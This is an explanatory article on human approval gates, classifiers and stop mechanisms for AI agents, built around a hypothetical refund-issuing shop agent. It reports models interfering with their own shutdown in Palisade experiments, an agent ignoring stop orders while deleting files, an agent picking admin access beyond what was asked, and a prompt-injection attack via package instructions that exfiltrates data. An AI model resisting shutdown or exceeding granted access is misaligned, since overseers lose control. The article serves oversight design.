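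In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) changed the harness to treat "stop openclaw", even followed by exclamation marks, and "do not do that" as commands to abort. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's orders would now end the run without the model having to interpret them. The phrases are so close to hers that her case probably prompted the change.

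However, the phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "Stop, those are my tax receipts" would go to the model as ordinary text. A stop button avoids this problem. OpenClaw also tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes started by its command tool, which is little help when the agent isn't following instructions. None of these changes addresses the first failure. To prevent it, the harness would have had to hold every deletion until Yue approved it, regardless of what remained in the model's context.

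### What an approval gate has to do

An approval gate can depend on the tool, its arguments or earlier events in the turn. A shop might require approval for any refund over $200, for an email to an address that isn't on the order, or for any payment after the agent has read a customer's note. Instructing the model to request approval is also useful, because it can recognise cases the developer didn't list. But the model can overlook the instruction, misjudge whether it applies or treat an earlier approval as covering a new action. A gate in the harness holds any call that meets its conditions, even if the model makes one of these mistakes.

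The person approving a call also needs to see what will run. Suppose the agent writes "Refunding the late order" and calls `issue_refund` for $380 on order 4471, which cost $38. An employee who sees only the sentence will probably approve the refund. The harness should build the approval screen from the call, with the order number, amount and customer's name, and add the price and delivery date from the shop's database. The employee can then see that the refund is more than the price.

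An approval screen can mislead users even when it displays the command. Before version 2026.2.24, a command in OpenClaw could carry extra parts that didn't appear in the approval text, so users might run something they hadn't approved. The update ties the text to the full command and rejects mismatches. It also refuses commands wrapped in too many layers for the software to unpack, which could previously bypass approval.

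In Codex, the harness receives the pending command and the folder it will run in. According to OpenAI, the user can accept or decline the command once, accept it for the whole session, or add a rule that allows similar commands in future. Session-wide approval is reasonable for running tests, but with refunds, approving one $38 payment would also approve every later payment in the session. The shop should limit each approval to one call with its exact arguments, set the approval to expire, and ask again if the amount changes.

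### Why more prompts can mean less checking

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the prompt did no harm.

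Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode's classifier. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, catching about 17% early in a session, and fatigue lowered that rate to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

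Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the classifier, the main alternative to manual review. The testers also had little to lose, so an employee spending the shop's money might read more carefully. The employee would also find "$380 to order 4471" easier to judge than a shell command. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak safeguard for coding agents.

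People also switch approval prompts off, so a developer who adds one as a precaution may end up with a user who sees none. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 43% of active users of the command-line version have written rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

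People object more often when they are asked to approve a larger decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. The shop could replace ten refund prompts with one table of ten names and amounts. If the employee approves the table, the harness can pay exactly those refunds and ask again only if the agent proposes something different.

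The other approach is to let software do the routine checking. Auto mode's classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. If it blocks a call, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which the classifier blocked. Cursor uses a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

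Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

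Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, and the download tool steals data. Each command looks normal, so he doubts any classifier could catch the attack, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. With its own price check, the shop can ask the employee to review only refunds that are unusually large or that the code can't verify.

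### OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests a short policy based on the type of request. If the user asks for an explanation, review or plan, the model should inspect the material and report back without changing anything. If the user asks it to build or fix something, it can make local changes within the scope of the request and run harmless tests without asking. It needs confirmation before writing to outside systems, taking destructive actions, making purchases or materially expanding the task. OpenAI advises developers to state each rule once, because repeating "ask first" can lead to needless approval requests.

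GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask, so OpenAI offers prompts that tell it to "bias towards action" and continue until the goal is complete, unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. Under these prompts, the model should finish all the work it is already authorised to do before asking for approval, so that the user decides on a concrete result as the final step. It doesn't need permission for work that is reversible, that the user authorised earlier, or that the request strongly implies.

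Suppose the employee writes, "Can you refund the late orders on this list?" Under the GPT-5.6 policy, a refund is a write to an outside system, so the agent asks first. If it asks before the lookups, the employee has to approve refunds without knowing the amounts. With the Astra prompts, the agent checks the dates, works out the amounts, drafts the emails and then presents everything together. But the same prompts treat "can you" as an instruction to act, so the model could take the request as authorisation and pay the refunds without asking.

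The GPT-5.6 policy is better when a wrong action would do serious harm, because its categories are fairly easy to apply and the developer can build the same ones into the harness. The Astra prompts are better when most of the work is reversible. They lead to fewer interruptions and give the person something specific to review, and the plan rejections in Claude Code suggest that people review more carefully when they have that. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and Astra as inclined to ask, so the two sets of advice correct opposite tendencies, and a developer who moves an old "ask first" prompt to Astra may get far more pauses. The shop can use the Astra prompts to have the model prepare the work, and keep the harness's gate on `issue_refund` so that the model never decides whether the request implied approval.

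### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval by default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

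Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each step. The Decoder, reporting the same figures, emphasises that these users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. The data fit either reading. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the tool presumably left before reaching 750 sessions.

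In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because their requirements had changed. Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

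The company also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that other developers had built with its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Claude's classifications tended to overstate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

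Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That suits software, where a developer can test the code and undo a bad change, better than it suits refunds. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the shop's agent could pay several customers in that time. By the time an employee notices the wrong amount, the money has gone, so the few actions that nobody can reverse still need a person's approval first.

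### Do models resist being shut down?

An agent might also act to prevent a shutdown. In May 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported an experiment in which models solved a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down before they finished the problems. The researchers had instructed them to allow this. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never interfered when given that instruction, but without it Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

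Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, proposed a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and nothing established which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

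Palisade's researchers then varied the instructions in a much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), with more than 100,000 trials and thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions greatly changed how often models interfered with shutdown, which supports the DeepMind explanation. But some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, in one case 97% of the time. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, although that is supposed to carry more authority than a user message.

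These experiments don't show that models want to survive. Changes in wording easily change the result, which may mean the models resolved a conflict between instructions badly. But the shop has the same conflict whenever an employee presses stop with six refunds unpaid, and the cause makes no difference to the customers. The models could interfere because the shutdown mechanism was on a computer they controlled, so the shop should keep its stop switch, permission rules and credentials where the agent can't change them.

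Palisade suggested that training may reward models for getting around obstacles more than for following instructions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), a theoretical paper, had examined a similar problem nine years earlier. It describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. Suppose sorting earns 2 points and fetching earns 3, but rain interrupts half the fetching trips, which then earn nothing. Fetching then averages 1.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

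Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether it does can depend on a small difference in the learning rule. Two common methods estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward *r* plus the value of what follows, discounted by a factor *γ*:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × max Q(*s*′, *a*)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × Q(*s*′, *a*′)

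Here *s*′ is the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available there, even if a person forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the agent actually takes, so a forced stop lowers its estimate and the agent learns to avoid situations where people intervene. The paper proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't unless it is modified. The proof requires that interruptions sometimes fail, particularly early on, so that the agent can find out what would have happened without them.

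The result doesn't apply directly to language models, which are trained differently and don't update these estimates during a turn. But it points to a risk in training them. If the model gets no reward for an exercise whenever someone stops it, it could learn to avoid being stopped. A developer could leave interrupted runs out of the training data, or reward the model for stopping cleanly.

### Company rules on stopping

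Microsoft has proposed requiring its models to accept shutdown. Its draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), puts human control ahead of capability and task completion. If a model can finish a task only by working around a rule, it must leave the task unfinished. Under the draft, a model in Palisade's experiment would therefore have to accept the shutdown. Microsoft hasn't used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it.

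Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants an authorised person always to be able to stop an advanced AI model mid-task, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He compares such a model to a powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. This control doesn't depend on the model's training, but a company that adopts it has to decide who is authorised. The shop could let any employee press stop but require a manager to restart the refunds, since an unnecessary stop would delay refunds by a few minutes, while an unwise restart could send money to the wrong customers.
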